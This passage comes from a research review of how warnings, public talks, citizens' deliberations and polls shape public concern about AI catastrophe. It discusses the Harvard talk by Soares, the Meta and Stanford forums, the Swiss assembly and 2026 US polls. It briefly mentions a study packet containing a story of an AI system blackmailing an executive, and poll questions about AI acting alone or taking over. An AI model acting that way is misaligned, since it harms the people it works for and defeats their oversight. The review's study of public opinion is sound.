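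The focus groups provide the only direct evidence here about the effect of the messenger, but Engagious changed the messenger and the message together, so their effects can't be separated. Conservatives might have rejected the same warning from anyone, or they might distrust technology executives, as many people in the Seismic Foundation's survey did. An inexpensive experiment could settle this by giving everyone the same warning but attributing it to different people, such as a company head, a university scientist, a general and a bishop.

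Engagious's script moves from current harms to catastrophe and then to laws. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, instead advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. The institute's research was much larger than Engagious's, with 8,255 people taking part in interviews, group discussions and survey experiments between December 2022 and August 2024, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). But the institute was trying to build understanding of AI's social effects, while Engagious was trying to build support for safety laws, so each approach could be right for its own aim.

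### Why the results seem to disagree

These studies measured different outcomes and compared extinction warnings with different things, so a campaigner who reads the studies together might conclude that such warnings work, that they are the worst possible message, and that they work only with a good example.

| Study | What people judged | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely it is and how much it would matter | People who read nothing |
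| Hou and colleagues, packet on catastrophic risk | AI's effect on society, safety testing and other subjects | Their own earlier answers |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which of four messages was best and which was worst | The other messages |
| Engagious | How convincing a script was as they listened | An earlier script, with no published scores |

A nurse with two children might read a headline about extinction and raise her rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, which would count as a success for the headline. If asked which of four messages would make her write to her senator, she might still pick the one about children. If told that Sam Altman is worried, she might suspect he is advertising. These responses are consistent, because her concern can rise even though another subject is more likely to make her act and she doesn't find Altman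 believable.

Only the question about action bears directly on mobilisation, and even there the evidence is about what people prefer or say they would do. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment gave participants the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of the paper doesn't report how many signed. That figure would be useful because signing takes a little more effort than rating one's worry on a scale.

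Wilson's pilot study asked 100 people whether their views had changed. Their answers have the same weakness as those from viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*, and people may also say out of politeness that a warning they have just read changed their minds. The pilot may help to choose messages for a larger test, but its figures can't be compared with the effects in the randomised experiments.

The difference between a believable danger and a vague one could also explain part of the disagreement. Hou and colleagues' packet included a detailed story of an AI system blackmailing an executive, and Engagious's second script described a real attack. The worst-performing messages in Trippenbach and colleagues' test were single sentences, too short to include a story or evidence. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has compared a sentence about extinction with a page about it in the same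 experiment, but it would be easy to test.

### How long the effects last, and what happens when someone replies

None of these researchers reports following up with participants weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi used new people for each experiment, and Hou and colleagues say that longer-term effects remain to be studied. The best guide to how long effects last is still the research on films, in which thoughts about nuclear war faded within weeks and people who meant to cut their emissions mostly didn't. A few headlines are unlikely to have a more lasting effect than *The Day After*. But people see headlines about AI every day, and repetition might sustain an effect that would fade after a single reading.

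We know almost as little about whether the effects last once people hear counter-arguments. In the experiments on catastrophic risk, people read one side and answered questions immediately afterwards. Outside the laboratory, they would soon hear a company or a politician say that the danger is imaginary or that China will win the AI race. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, showed some participants tweets with competing views, but the tweets were about AI image generators, a debate over art and artists' livelihoods.

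Engagious tested a script in favour of AI regulation and an optimistic script written to oppose it. People didn't believe the optimistic script's promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is encouraging for campaigners but weak evidence, because the firm had little reason to write the best case against regulation. A real opponent would choose more modest claims. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed American voters' reactions to statements by public figures. Only 18% disagreed with one that promised enormous gains in quality of life from faster science and higher productivity. Respondents supported AI more as a tool for science than as a moral cause, so an opponent who talks about new medicines will probably do better than one who promises to transform civilisation.

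A study of whether the effects last would have to be large. Suppose that within a month, half the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on the five-point scale disappeared and half the participants dropped out. By a rough calculation from their figures, an experiment the size of their third would then have a less than even chance of detecting the remaining effect. To be reasonably sure of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group still answering after a month, and more if they wanted to show half of them a rebuttal.

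## Public talks and citizens' deliberations on AI, measured before and after

At a public talk, people listen to a warning about AI for an hour or so and can question the speaker. At a citizens' deliberation, they may spend days on the subject, hear from several experts and argue with each other. Organisers of both have surveyed participants before and after. People were more worried after a talk on extinction, while those who deliberated on AI mostly became more positive about it.

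### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed. Soares summarised the book's case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

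People answered anonymously on their phones. For the main question, they chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, to estimate how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares had answers from 129 people before the talk and 113 afterwards, and could match the two sets for 89 people.

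The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but it could only move by a whole range at a time. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

| How much people said they had already heard | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
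| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for people who had heard only a little is unlikely to be luck. Nine of them changed their answer, and all nine gave a higher one. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of nine rises would have been (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. The fall among self-described experts could easily be luck, because only two of them changed their answer.

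People who already knew the arguments may have had less to learn from the talk. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only afterward, and people who had just changed their minds may have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would produce the same pattern.

The audience was also unusually worried to begin with. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%, although their question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of Soares's audience agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Even an accurate measurement of how this audience changed would be weak evidence of how the talk would affect people who had not chosen to attend.

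The comparison leaves out half the audience. If some of the 40 people who answered only before the talk were unconvinced and left early, the average change across the whole audience was probably smaller than the reported change.

Like Hou and colleagues' test of a packet of alarming articles, this survey had no control group, and people could guess which answer the speaker hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and think anonymity helped. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really changed their minds, but an hour with a confident speaker can make people surer without teaching them much, and the survey did not test their knowledge.

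Kestin put the counterarguments fairly, as far as one can tell from the paper, but nobody on stage held those views and defended them. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk and is president of an organisation that campaigns on the danger he was describing. The paper discloses most of its weaknesses, but somebody with no stake in the result should run the next study. They could question a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it, so that nobody sees the question twice on the day, and follow up with everyone a month later.

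### How a mini-public works

The Harvard audience chose itself. Organisers of a mini-public try to prevent this by inviting people at random and then picking a balanced group from those who accept. An early model was the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology, a body that advised parliament, first held in 1987. (The Board began by recruiting through newspaper advertisements and only later wrote to people at random.)

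A panel of about 14 lay people met over two weekends to learn the basics, decide which questions mattered and help choose the experts. The panel then questioned the experts in public, withdrew to write a report that every member could accept, and read it out. The experts could correct mistakes of fact but could not influence the conclusions. After the first conference, on genetic engineering in industry and farming, the Danish parliament left genetic work on animals out of its new biotechnology research programme.

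Most participants in Britain's *GM Nation?* debate, held in the summer of 2003, were self-selected rather than chosen by lottery. The government wanted to hear from the public before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Anyone could attend one of several hundred local meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and the great majority of them were hostile to GM crops.

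Independent evaluators, led by the sociologist Tom Horlick-Jones, compared these answers with a survey of a representative sample of the public. They found that the general public was also sceptical, but much less hostile and much more often undecided than the people who came to the open meetings. The meetings had attracted people who already cared about the subject. The questionnaires correctly showed that opponents outnumbered supporters, but they badly overstated how settled public opinion was.

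The organisers had also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the subject for closed discussion groups. They reported that as participants learned more, they accepted some of the possible benefits of GM crops but became more worried about the risks. So deliberation doesn't always reassure people, even when the organisers keep campaigners out.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s. It involves more people than a consensus conference and doesn't require them to agree. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, question experts who disagree with each other, and give their final opinions privately. In the online events that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, discussion groups usually have 5 to 12 members, who write and rank their own questions for the experts. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), Fishkin and his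 colleagues have often found large changes in average opinion, and participants tend to know more by the end.

### Meta's forums on chatbots

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run several deliberative polls on AI with Meta. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how AI chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people filled in the questionnaires without deliberating. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares the two groups.

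The polling company YouGov found the participants by interviewing about 16,000 people who had signed up to answer its online surveys. A third were interested in deliberating. The organisers invited most of these people and kept the rest as a control group. This is a good design because everyone in both groups had expressed interest. But only 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The people who attended the weekend may have differed from the controls in ways that weighting by age and education can't correct.

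The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries. It went from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, the largest increase. But Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group only on 36 policy proposals, not on this general question, so other events could account for part of the rise. The share of American participants who had tried ChatGPT or something similar also rose, from 59.5% to 71.3%, and some may have become more positive because they liked it.

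The results for the proposals are better evidence of the effect of deliberation. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the figures below are the change in their average rating minus the change in the control group's average.

| A chatbot should use past conversations to improve the service | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user doesn't know | −1.1 | −0.5, could be chance | −0.5 | −0.6 |
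| If the user knows, and can see and delete the history | +0.6 | +0.3, could be chance | +1.0 | +0.5 |

People became more opposed to a company using their chatbot conversations secretly, but more willing to let it do so openly. Agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, even as people in both countries became more positive about AI overall.

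Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons passed the usual test of significance, and chance alone would produce about seven. So most of the 30 are probably real, but some are doubtful. The biggest change in Germany was a one-point shift towards chatbots that take their information mainly from national organisations, but about half of it came from a fall in support among the German controls. The two German groups had also differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone deliberated, which makes their comparison less reliable.

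Alice Siu, associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, says in the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* that the shift towards a positive view was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. At Harvard, the less familiar people also changed their views the most, but they became more alarmed. If both findings hold up, the people who know least about AI are the easiest to persuade either way, and whoever organises their first serious discussion of it has considerable influence. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that researchers still don't know how much the increase in optimism varies between demographic groups.

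Meta and Stanford repeated the exercise in October 2024 with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 controls. The subject was AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with less supervision than a chatbot. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the belief that AI is beneficial rose sharply in several countries. Participants still wanted agents to ask before remembering their preferences and to disclose the tasks they had done. They also learned some facts about AI, but technical questions, such as why AI systems make things up, remained difficult.

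### Panels on AI policy

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab moved from deliberations about products to one about a law. Its paper *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulated software that makes predictions and decisions about people, for instance in hiring, health care and housing. The lab recruited 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

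Even a well-run poll with 52 people can miss a real change. If researchers compared only the final answers of the Colorado participants and controls, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points, compared with nine for the national groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after the event reduces the margin, but a modest shift among the Coloradans would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

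The People's Panel on AI was smaller still, with 12 members. Connected by Data, a British organisation that wants the public to have more say over data and AI, ran it during the AI Fringe, a week of events alongside the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*, the members met online for two hours and then spent four days in London. They attended talks, tried out generative AI, questioned scientists one to one and presented their recommendations on the Friday.

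Each member made up eight percentage points of the panel, so percentages before and after would have meant very little. Connected by Data also offers an independent evaluation, which suits a group this small better because an observer can judge whether lay people followed the debates and got answers to their questions. The organisation says the panel demonstrated the "feasibility, utility and value" of having the public review such events. Feasibility is the easiest of the three to accept. Utility depends on whether anyone in government or industry acted differently afterwards.

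A Swiss assembly in November 2025 came closest to the standard method of choosing members by lottery. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people invited, 734 answered the questionnaire that came with the invitation, and 177 of those were willing to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 of these volunteers, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

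| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a university-level education | 44% | 49% | 38% |
| Placed themselves clearly on the right | 11% | 7% | 8% |

The draw more than corrected the surplus of graduates among the volunteers, but it could not account for the nine in ten people who never replied. The organisers suspect that some of them felt they didn't know enough about AI, and these may be the people whose views would have changed most.

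Participants spent the first weekend hearing from experts and politicians and listing the issues that mattered to them. On the second weekend they narrowed the list to five issues, then drafted proposals and voted on them. They ended up with 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label to certify that a person made something, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In the exit survey, which 39 people completed, participants reported a more favourable view of AI on average. The organisers mention no control group, and participants may have viewed AI more favourably because they had enjoyed their four days as guests of an AI research centre.

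### Why worry rose at Harvard but not in the forums

The events differed in at least four ways that could explain the results.

| | Harvard talk | Meta's 2023 forum | Swiss assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely is AI to cause extinction or permanent loss of power? | How should chatbots treat their users? | What should society and politicians do about AI? |
| Material | A summary of a book's case that AI threatens extinction | Arguments for and against each proposal | Introductory lectures and hearings |
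| Speakers | One author, and a moderator who raised objections | Experts who disagreed with each other | AI researchers, a technology-policy group and two members of parliament |
| Who came | People who chose the talk | Survey-panel members who gave up a weekend | Volunteers from a random mailing |

The question asked probably matters most. Someone can believe that AI is doing more good than harm today and also that it might wipe out humanity if nobody restrains the companies. The forum's question about AI's impact would measure only the first belief. The forums didn't measure worry about extinction, so they haven't shown that deliberation reduces it.

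The forum's proposals also included remedies. A person worried about privacy could vote for the right to delete her chat history and go home feeling that something could be done. The talk presented a much larger problem, and in the survey its audience were asked to assume that nobody would interfere with the companies. The talk may have left people feeling powerless, as *The Day After* seems to have done, but nobody asked the Harvard audience about that.

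The materials and speakers may also explain part of the difference. Participants in Meta's forum read arguments for and against each proposal, while the Harvard audience heard mainly from an author who thinks the danger is extreme. But balanced materials don't always reassure people, as the closed groups in *GM Nation?* showed.

The makeup of the audience explains well why the Harvard estimates started at 50%, but it explains less well why they rose, since the people who knew least started with much the same estimates as everyone else. Kestin and Soares recorded the event, so a researcher could easily test the audience's effect by showing the recording to a random sample. Another sample could watch a debate of the same length between Soares and a well-prepared critic. If estimates rose as much after the debate, the balance of speakers would matter less than it seems to.

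### Would a panel worry about catastrophe?

Organisers seem rarely to have asked mini-publics directly about catastrophic risk, though the Swiss assembly was free to raise the subject. Before it met, 63% of the survey's respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. This concern ranked fourth of six, above job losses and biased decisions but well below hacking and deepfakes. When respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI made up 21% of the choices, more than twice the share for unemployment.

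Yet none of the five issues that the 40 participants finally chose was about losing control of AI. They came closest in their introduction, under the heading "AI, good servant, bad master", where they asked for limits on what AI systems can decide by themselves. Perhaps the subject seemed less urgent to them once they had discussed it. They may also have heard little about it, which would have made them less likely to write proposals about it during their four days of work. The organisers' summary of the expert sessions covers how AI works, open models, digital sovereignty and data security, but not loss of control.

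The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) gives a rough idea of how Americans rank the danger from advanced AI without deliberation. In June 2023 the project asked about 1,000 people, selected to match the population, for their priorities in keeping the public safe from AI. They chose between pairs of statements and could add their own. When the project sorted the 136 statements into 15 categories, "Advanced AI", which included AI taking over or developing a survival instinct, came sixth. The top three categories were about oversight, understanding and governance, so advanced AI was third among the specific dangers, after misuse and unreliable performance.

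The peace group Project Save the World held an inquiry into AI risk. *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (Peace Magazine, 2026) calls for a standing global mini-public, an assembly whose members would be chosen by lottery and serve for two or three years at most. The assembly is only a proposal, so we don't know what its members would conclude.

A panel could not settle how likely a catastrophe is, because the experts it would rely on disagree widely. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that citizens are well placed to decide how much risk a society should accept and for what purpose, and to judge afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. Specialists should diagnose technical incidents and respond to emergencies, within limits that an assembly could set in advance. On this view, organisers might ask a panel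 what evidence of safety a company should have to produce before it trains a more capable system, or when officials may order a shutdown.

Choosing the speakers would be unusually difficult. Pairing an expert who expects extinction with one who dismisses the possibility would balance the debate but might misrepresent the profession, in which most people hold views in between. Letting the lay panel help choose the experts, as in Denmark, would at least take part of that decision away from the organisers.

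### Objections to mini-publics

One fair criticism of mini-publics is that whoever pays for them also chooses the question. Meta picked the four countries in its 2023 forum, and participants discussed how chatbots should behave, which takes for granted that companies will build them. The Collective Intelligence Project, which partnered with OpenAI on its exercise, removed statements it couldn't act on, and gave "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" as an example. Removing them made sense because the exercise was meant to decide which tests companies should run. But the finding that people reject the "Wild West" and want regulation is less informative when they couldn't vote for no AI at all.

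Organisers usually reply that outsiders check the materials. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India, in partnership with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing papers for balance and accuracy. Participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance and wanted safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Vetting can make the arguments about each proposal fair, but it helps less if the sponsor's agenda leaves out a proposal that people would have wanted to discuss.

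Participants can also set some of the agenda themselves. In the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise, the five top-ranked statements all came from members of the public rather than from the project's own list of 92. The Swiss participants also chose their own issues, but the host may still have influenced their proposals. EPFL, a technical university that develops AI, hosted the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied its main speaker, and one of the proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research at EPFL and other universities. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. They may have reached the same view without any influence, since universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey, but this would be easier to believe if another institution had hosted the assembly.

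Another objection is that hardly anyone takes part. The Swiss assembly had one member for every 175 invitation letters, and the People's Panel had only 12 members. Defenders answer that the aim is to find out what ordinary people think once they have had time to learn, and that a fairly chosen group is enough for this. That answer is reasonable for Meta's 1,545 participants, weaker for the Swiss assembly's 40 and very weak for the People's Panel. It also doesn't address salience, because people who didn't take part learned nothing from the deliberations.

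Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review is a partial remedy. A panel of about two dozen voters studies a measure before it goes to a referendum and writes a one-page statement, which the state includes in the pamphlet it sends to every household with a voter. Researchers have found that people who read these statements know more about the measure. A podcast about this scheme partly inspired the People's Panel, whose members also reached people outside their group. They spoke at a technology industry conference that December and took part in a session with more than 40 people from 11 companies, but this was still an audience of specialists.

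The most serious complaint is that the people in charge ignore the recommendations. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, with 150 members chosen by lot, made 149 proposals in 2020 after President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter". He then rejected some and his government weakened others, and when the members reconvened they gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. In Colorado, the legislature narrowed the AI law in 2026, a few months after the Stanford lab's participants had discussed it, but nothing suggests that the deliberation affected the outcome. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes other pressures on the state, a federal lawsuit and an executive order critical of such laws.

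The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* recommends that governments build public deliberation into the international bodies that govern AI instead of adding it as a one-off event. This would at least oblige somebody to respond to what the public concludes. The Collective Intelligence Project had obtained a modest version of that commitment from OpenAI, which agreed to meet with six of the participants and respond to the findings. The company agreed that people might rely too much on AI and that the problem needed more thorough testing, but it described work it was already doing and set no deadline for anything new.

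South Korea has gone much further with a different technology. In 2017, President Moon Jae-in suspended work on two half-built nuclear reactors that he had promised to scrap. His government then asked a panel of citizens whether to finish them and committed to respecting the result. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes how the organisers surveyed participants before they received any information, after they had studied the materials, and again after a three-day session, which helps to separate the effect of reading from the effect of discussion. Of the 471 people who finished, 59.5% wanted construction to resume, and the government resumed it despite the president's promise. The panel had a yes-or-no question about something the government could do at once. A panel on AI would be more likely to be heeded if it were asked a similar question, such as whether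 a public hospital should buy a particular system, than if it were asked what the world should do about superintelligence.

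## What opinion polls can and cannot say about the effect of engagement

Most people have never been to a talk on AI or sat on a citizens' panel, so opinion polls are the main way to find out what they think. In the autumn of 2026, pollsters questioned Americans about AI almost every week. They found a great deal of worry, but it is much harder to tell from the figures whether any film, book or campaign caused it.

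### American opinion in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Politico had asked 2,064 adults a similar question two weeks earlier, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October and found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

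Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most people also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

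Most Americans also want AI companies to go more slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many wanted it to protect workers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

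Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction sincerely believe it, and only 26% took the warnings for marketing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying". That goes too far, since a person can believe that an executive is sincere and still think he is wrong, or not want him in charge of the technology. "Terrified" is also too strong, because Politico asked people how big the risk was, not how they felt about it.

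### How 73%, 63% and 33% can all be right

Much of the difference between the three headline figures for how many Americans fear extinction comes from which answers each one includes. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian report on Politico's poll, gives the full range of answers, so we can compare them with Quinnipiac's.

| | Quinnipiac: how concerned are you? | Politico: how big is the risk? |
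|---|---|---|
| Strongest answers | 38% very concerned | 37% almost certain or significant |
| Middle answer | 35% somewhat concerned | 26% moderate |
| Weakest answers | 25% not so concerned or not at all | 22% very small or none |
| No answer | 2% | 15% |

The 73% and the 63% both include people who chose the middle answer. Without them, the figures are 38% and 37%, close to the 33% who saw a high risk in October. The gap between 73% and 63% is mostly due to people who gave no answer. Among those who answered, 74% chose a middle or strong option in both polls. The match is partly luck because the questions were so different, but the poll results are clearly much closer than the headlines suggest.

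Poll results also depend on how the questions are worded. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI will wipe out humanity. She would probably tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, since the outcome would be terrible, and this would put her in the 73%. She might call the risk moderate, which would put her in the 63%, but she wouldn't call it high, so she wouldn't be in the 33%. Quinnipiac also asked about AI that "could potentially" threaten survival, and it is easy to agree that something could potentially happen.

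Some people will call almost any disaster likely when a pollster suggests it. An earlier YouGov poll asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. In that poll, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it, while 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion. Answers about AI still have some value, but a pollster who asks only about AI can't tell how many of the people who call it a likely cause would say the same of an alien invasion.

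Answers to policy questions are just as sensitive to the choices offered. Politico offered two choices, and 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a milder option if a pollster offered it, which fits CBS's finding that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it.

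People's general view of AI also depends on which part of life they have in mind. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from April in which voters who thought AI hurts privacy outnumbered those who thought it helps by 50 percentage points. For daily life, the difference was only five points.

### Where AI ranks against other issues

People can say they are concerned about an issue without ranking it above others, so pollsters also ask them to choose between issues. The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Even if everyone in that 6% expected extinction, about three-quarters of those who expected it must have named other issues.

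If people meant their answers literally, it is strange that they ranked the end of humanity below grocery prices. They may think it is a long way off, or that no politician can do anything about it. Some may just have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered.

The midterm elections on 3 November gave a better test of salience, because the exit polls covered people who had just voted. When voters chose the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, although immigration was second among Republican voters (CBS News, 2026). But when asked separately about AI data centres, more than half of voters called them a major factor in their vote, though they weren't the most important one (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

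These results are compatible, because a voter can call five things a major factor but can pick only one as the most important. Still, answers to the second question show that AI had become an election issue, while answers to the first don't. Voters were mostly thinking of data centres. Large majorities opposed one in their own community, and people who live near one complain of noise and worry about water and electricity prices. Views on data centres were correlated with wider views of AI, but a vote against a data centre is poor evidence of concern about losing control of AI.

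Lists of fears can make AI look more salient than it is. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears ranked AI harming the political process third in 2026, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI harming the economy seventh. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* presented this as a rise in AI's ranking. But Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek account of the same survey, explains that the researchers had never included specific questions about AI before, so AI had no earlier ranking.

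The differences between ranks are also small. AI's harm to politics frightened 51.9% of people, against 51.8% for a loved one falling seriously ill and 49.7% for AI's harm to the economy. With 1,221 respondents, chance alone could have changed the order. Respondents rated each fear separately, so a high rank doesn't mean that people think of AI unprompted.

### Has concern risen after a film, a book or a warning?

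Pollsters can only find out whether concern has risen by asking the same question in the same words each time, and few have done so for long. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that the empirical ones hardly ever covered artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI that most extinction warnings are about. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of British and American polling, found mixed evidence on whether attitudes were changing.

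The most useful series began with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When people answered | Very or somewhat concerned | Number of adults |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |

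The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI, Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit all came between the first two polls. YouGov's November figure was still three points lower than its April one, a difference barely larger than chance could produce, which suggests that the publicity didn't make Americans more worried in any lasting way. However, the April poll came less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so concern may already have been unusually high.

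The 2024 figure is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a separate survey with the same wording. Its respondents may have been a different mix of people, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. But the three figures give no evidence that concern was rising.

By September 2026 that had changed among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is the largest change in any of these series. If liberals make up about three in ten adults, this rise alone would add nearly six points to the national figure.

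A bestselling book, a documentary, the attack on Hugging Face and a change of president all fell between those two readings, so the rise can't be credited to any one of them. Political loyalty may help explain the difference between liberals and conservatives. Both groups could see the same films and read the same warnings, and if these had simply informed them, both should have become more worried. But President Trump plays down the danger, so his supporters may have discounted the warnings while his opponents took them more seriously.

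Concern about other aspects of AI has followed a similar pattern. An Associated Press poll, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, found that the share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in 2026. Liberals who dislike AI because of its environmental effects may also be more willing to believe other bad things about it.

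Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, although *The AI Doc*, the attack on Hugging Face and the company leaders' warnings had all come between the two polls or within days of the first. People could have become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives.

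Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that 39% said it was in September, the highest share yet, up from 36% in August. The margin of error on a change between polls of this size (1,277 people in September) is nearly four points, so the rise could be chance. The August poll also came after the July attack on Hugging Face, so even a real rise since August wouldn't be people's first reaction to the attack.

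### Why a national poll can miss a film's effect

National polls are a poor tool for detecting the effect of one film or book, because so few people see it. If we ignore the people who only hear about a film from others,

change in the national figure = share of adults reached × average change among those reached.

*The AI Doc* sold a little over 100,000 cinema tickets in its first two weeks, in a country of roughly 270 million adults. If none of those viewers had been worried about AI before the film and all of them were afterwards, the national share of worried adults would have risen by about 0.04 percentage points.

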